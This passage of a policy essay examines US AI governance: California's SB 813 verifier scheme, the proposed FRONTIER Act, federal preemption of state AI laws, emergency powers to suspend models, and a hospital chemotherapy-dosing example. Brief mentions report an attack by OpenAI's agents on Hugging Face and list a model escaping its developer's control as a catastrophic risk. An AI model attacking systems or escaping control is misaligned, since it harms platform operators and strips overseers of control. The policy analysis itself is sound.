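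California has adopted a weaker version in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. They may accept payment from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

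SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A company might still choose to, because courts can consider an audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm from its model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents this flexibility as a strength, but it also lets the companies with the most to hide avoid examination.

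Verifiers will struggle to be fully independent even if nobody tries to influence them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that when METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A model might overlook the same things as its close relative, which would be a common-cause failure, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. Public money would reduce verifiers' financial dependence, but they would also need models from several developers.

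The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to undergo verification. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover companies with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion developing AI over three years. Federally licensed verifiers could see these companies' unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is vague enough that two honest verifiers could disagree.

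### Who may make rules for AI in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on some of the same subjects. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states exceed it, or it can bar states from going further than the federal rule.

California enacted its main law on frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law lets companies and the public report safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines. It also directs a state department to recommend updates every year, which is a simple way to meet Ostrom's condition that people can revise the rules. New York then passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require annual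 independent safety audits of frontier developers.

*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) is a Democratic congresswoman's account of the attempts to block state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November instead of 50 state ones. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language the same month. They failed to get it into a defense bill.

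The administration then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which also describes these steps. Butler has a strong case, because an executive order lacks the force of an act of Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission lacked that power too.

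Pressure may change a law even when the legal argument behind the pressure is weak. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a narrower one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

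Congress has considered several versions of preemption since then. On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed "reverse federalism," in which states try out rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Two days later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft Great American AI Act by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act that summer. On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the House, Trahan called for federal rules that states could exceed, instead of rules that cap what states can require.

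| Proposal | State rules it would displace | What it would leave to states |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years | Little specific to AI |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Rules on frontier safety | Youth protection, energy and environmental policy, AI education |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | A broad range of AI rules, for three years | Protection of children, among other things |
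| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker rules on those subjects | Stronger rules |

On December 1, Trahan said the revised bill would also require developers to report near misses, give evaluators access inside the largest laboratories, and let the government order a company to correct or pause a model. Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Democrats take over the House in January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

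### One national rule or many trials

The best argument for a national rule is that developers usually offer the same model across the country, so a large state's rule on how they build it can affect people who had no vote on it. According to Biometric Update, the White House's March 2026 framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and said that states should not regulate it. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign powers that state officials do not have. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

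Scale also weakens the argument for letting states experiment with different rules. If a developer follows California's safety rule everywhere, nobody can compare California with a state that lacks the rule. States can still compare rules on how schools or hospitals may use AI, because one state can adopt such a rule while its neighbor doesn't. This is a good reason to let states govern most uses of AI while a national law covers how companies build frontier models.

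But state rules have been useful without such comparisons. They gave Congress working drafts while it failed to pass anything, and Illinois added audits. States can also keep enforcing rules if a national administration loses interest. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some of this overlap by letting state attorneys general seek penalties for violations of the federal law. Having one rule with many enforcers would spare developers conflicting demands, and enforcement would not depend on a single official.

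OpenAI describes the similarity among the California, New York and Illinois laws as an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt. The company would benefit from fewer sets of rules to follow, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The larger problem is that legislators have agreed on similar wording before anyone knows whether it works. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the state may not designate its first verifiers until 2028. Copying the wording nationally now would be policy diffusion but not yet institutional learning. Even after states have tried different rules and learned the results, harmonization helps only under some conditions.

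A floor would let states continue experimenting, though only with stricter rules. If the floor were too strict, no state could show that a lighter rule worked as well. Someone would also have to decide which rules count as stronger. One state might require companies to publish the details of a dangerous flaw, and another might require them to keep the details secret until they have fixed it. Each state could reasonably claim that its rule protects people more.

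Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. The clause's three-year limit was still a good idea, because it would reduce that harm by requiring Congress to look at the evidence and vote again.

### When one failure is enough

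In the ambulance example, more trials raised the chance of at least one success, which every town could copy. When a single failure can hurt everyone, the same arithmetic is an argument against having many organizations hold a model. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic, and each organization that holds it has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting this happen. The yearly risk of at least one such failure is about 5 percent with five organizations and nearly 40 percent with 50.

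If 50 organizations can each decide to release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for everybody, even if they all mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Polycentric governance usually protects people from an overconfident center by letting the others act differently, but the others' caution makes no difference once one organization has released the model.

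This is a strong objection to spreading the most dangerous capabilities widely, but a weaker one to polycentric governance, because a body can have authority over a model without possessing a copy. A court can restrain a nuclear power plant without owning a reactor. Five developers might be safer than 50, provided that courts, auditors and governments can still overrule each of the five.

Competition among even a few developers can be dangerous if each cuts safety work to get ahead. OpenAI reports early signs of AI accelerating its own development and expects this to increase competition between companies and between nations. A testing requirement that binds all developers would remove much of the advantage of skipping the tests, if the penalties are large enough. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is at most $1 million per violation per day. A very large developer that broke one rule for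 a whole year would owe at most $365 million, less than 4 percent of the minimum it would have spent on developing AI over three years. A company that expected a decisive lead might choose to pay. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day and could be a crime. Neither penalty would deter a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States.

Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. To prevent these, the authority to stop a model has to apply before its release. OpenAI proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If the tests ran late, the developer could go ahead. This keeps a slow agency from holding up useful models, but it also lets a developer release a dangerous one when the agency lacks the staff to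 finish testing on time.

A system with many bodies may also act too slowly. A professional society can spend a year agreeing on a standard, and by then a new model may have replaced the one it studied. A single agency can be slow too, but people know who should act. It would help to require less agreement for a temporary stop than for a permanent rule, so that one official could halt a dangerous model quickly and other bodies would then decide whether the halt should last.

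### A higher authority for a few hazards

These objections lead some people to favor a single center that controls frontier AI for the whole world. In the strongest version, one international body would carry out all the most dangerous training, so that nobody could race and fewer people could steal or misuse the results. The United States proposed a similar international authority for the dangerous parts of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The United States and China would find such a bargain difficult today, since each would have to trust the other not to train models in secret, although the scarcity of advanced chips makes secret training easier to detect. If the bargain succeeded, no outside rival could expose the center's mistakes, and the center's members might use it to lock in their own values.

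Cosmos Institute replies that a higher authority can handle a few such hazards and leave everything else to many centers of decision, as in Ostrom's nested enterprises. In Valencia, Spain, for example, irrigators' associations allocate the water within their own canals. For at least five centuries, a tribunal has supported the associations by settling disputes between them, without replacing them.

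The difficulty is in keeping the higher authority to its few tasks, since officials can describe almost anything as a national security risk. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power shows one way to limit it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarizes the main parts:

- A catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
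- A licensed verifier who finds that such a risk is imminent must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
- The secretary can then restrict or suspend a model. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would be much closer to general rules than the unexplained order that made Anthropic switch off its models in June 2026, although an administration could still cite other grounds for restricting a model.

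The bill also has a gap, because it covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. As training methods improve, developers will be able to reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so an equally dangerous model could later fall below the threshold. The summary describes officials' power to raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it.

A national law also cannot control foreign developers. OpenAI suggests that the AI safety institutes of different countries develop shared methods for checking whether governments keep their promises. The institutes can start this work before there is a treaty, and agreeing on how to measure a danger would make a later treaty easier to enforce.

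### Who could stop a cancer model

Suppose an American hospital wants to use a specialized version of a frontier AI model to recommend chemotherapy doses. The table shows who would decide what if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated the specialized version as a medical device.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
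| Whether to have the treatment | The patient | A court, in rare cases |
| What dose to prescribe | The oncologist | The hospital |
| Whether to buy the model, and for which patients | The hospital | State legislators, or the FDA if the model is unsafe |
| Whether a doctor's use of AI is competent | The state medical board | State courts and legislators |
| What malpractice insurance covers | The insurer | State insurance regulators and courts |
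| Whether the company may sell the model for medical use | The FDA | Federal courts and Congress |
| Whether the underlying frontier model is too dangerous to run | The secretary of commerce | Federal courts and Congress |
| Whether a Chinese company publishes a similar model | The company and the Chinese government | Nobody outside China |

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the model recommends too high a dose for patients with weak kidneys. The hospital can stop using it for those patients the same day, and other hospitals can check their own records. If they find the same error, the oncologists' society can warn its members, and insurers can charge more to clinics that ignore the warning. The FDA can seek a national recall if the company does not fix the problem. Harmed patients can sue, which gives the developer and the hospital a reason to find such errors early.

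Preemption could weaken this last check. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when a device has passed the FDA's strictest form of approval, federal law bars many state lawsuits claiming it was unsafe. A similar rule for medical AI would give companies more certainty, but patients would depend more on the FDA having been right.

A medical board can also be wrong, or protect doctors' incomes at patients' expense. When dentists on a North Carolina board tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, the Federal Trade Commission challenged them under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from that law, because practicing dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise them. If oncologists on a medical board banned a safe AI model to protect their jobs, the commission could similarly challenge the ban without having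 to decide for itself how doctors should treat cancer.

Suppose the dosing advice is excellent, but a verifier finds that the underlying frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither the hospital nor the medical board could do much about that. The verifier would refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could order the developer to restrict the model. A good order would let the dosing tool keep running if the developer could safely separate it from the dangerous capability. If not, the hospital would have to switch to its second supplier or rely on pharmacists who still know how to calculate doses.
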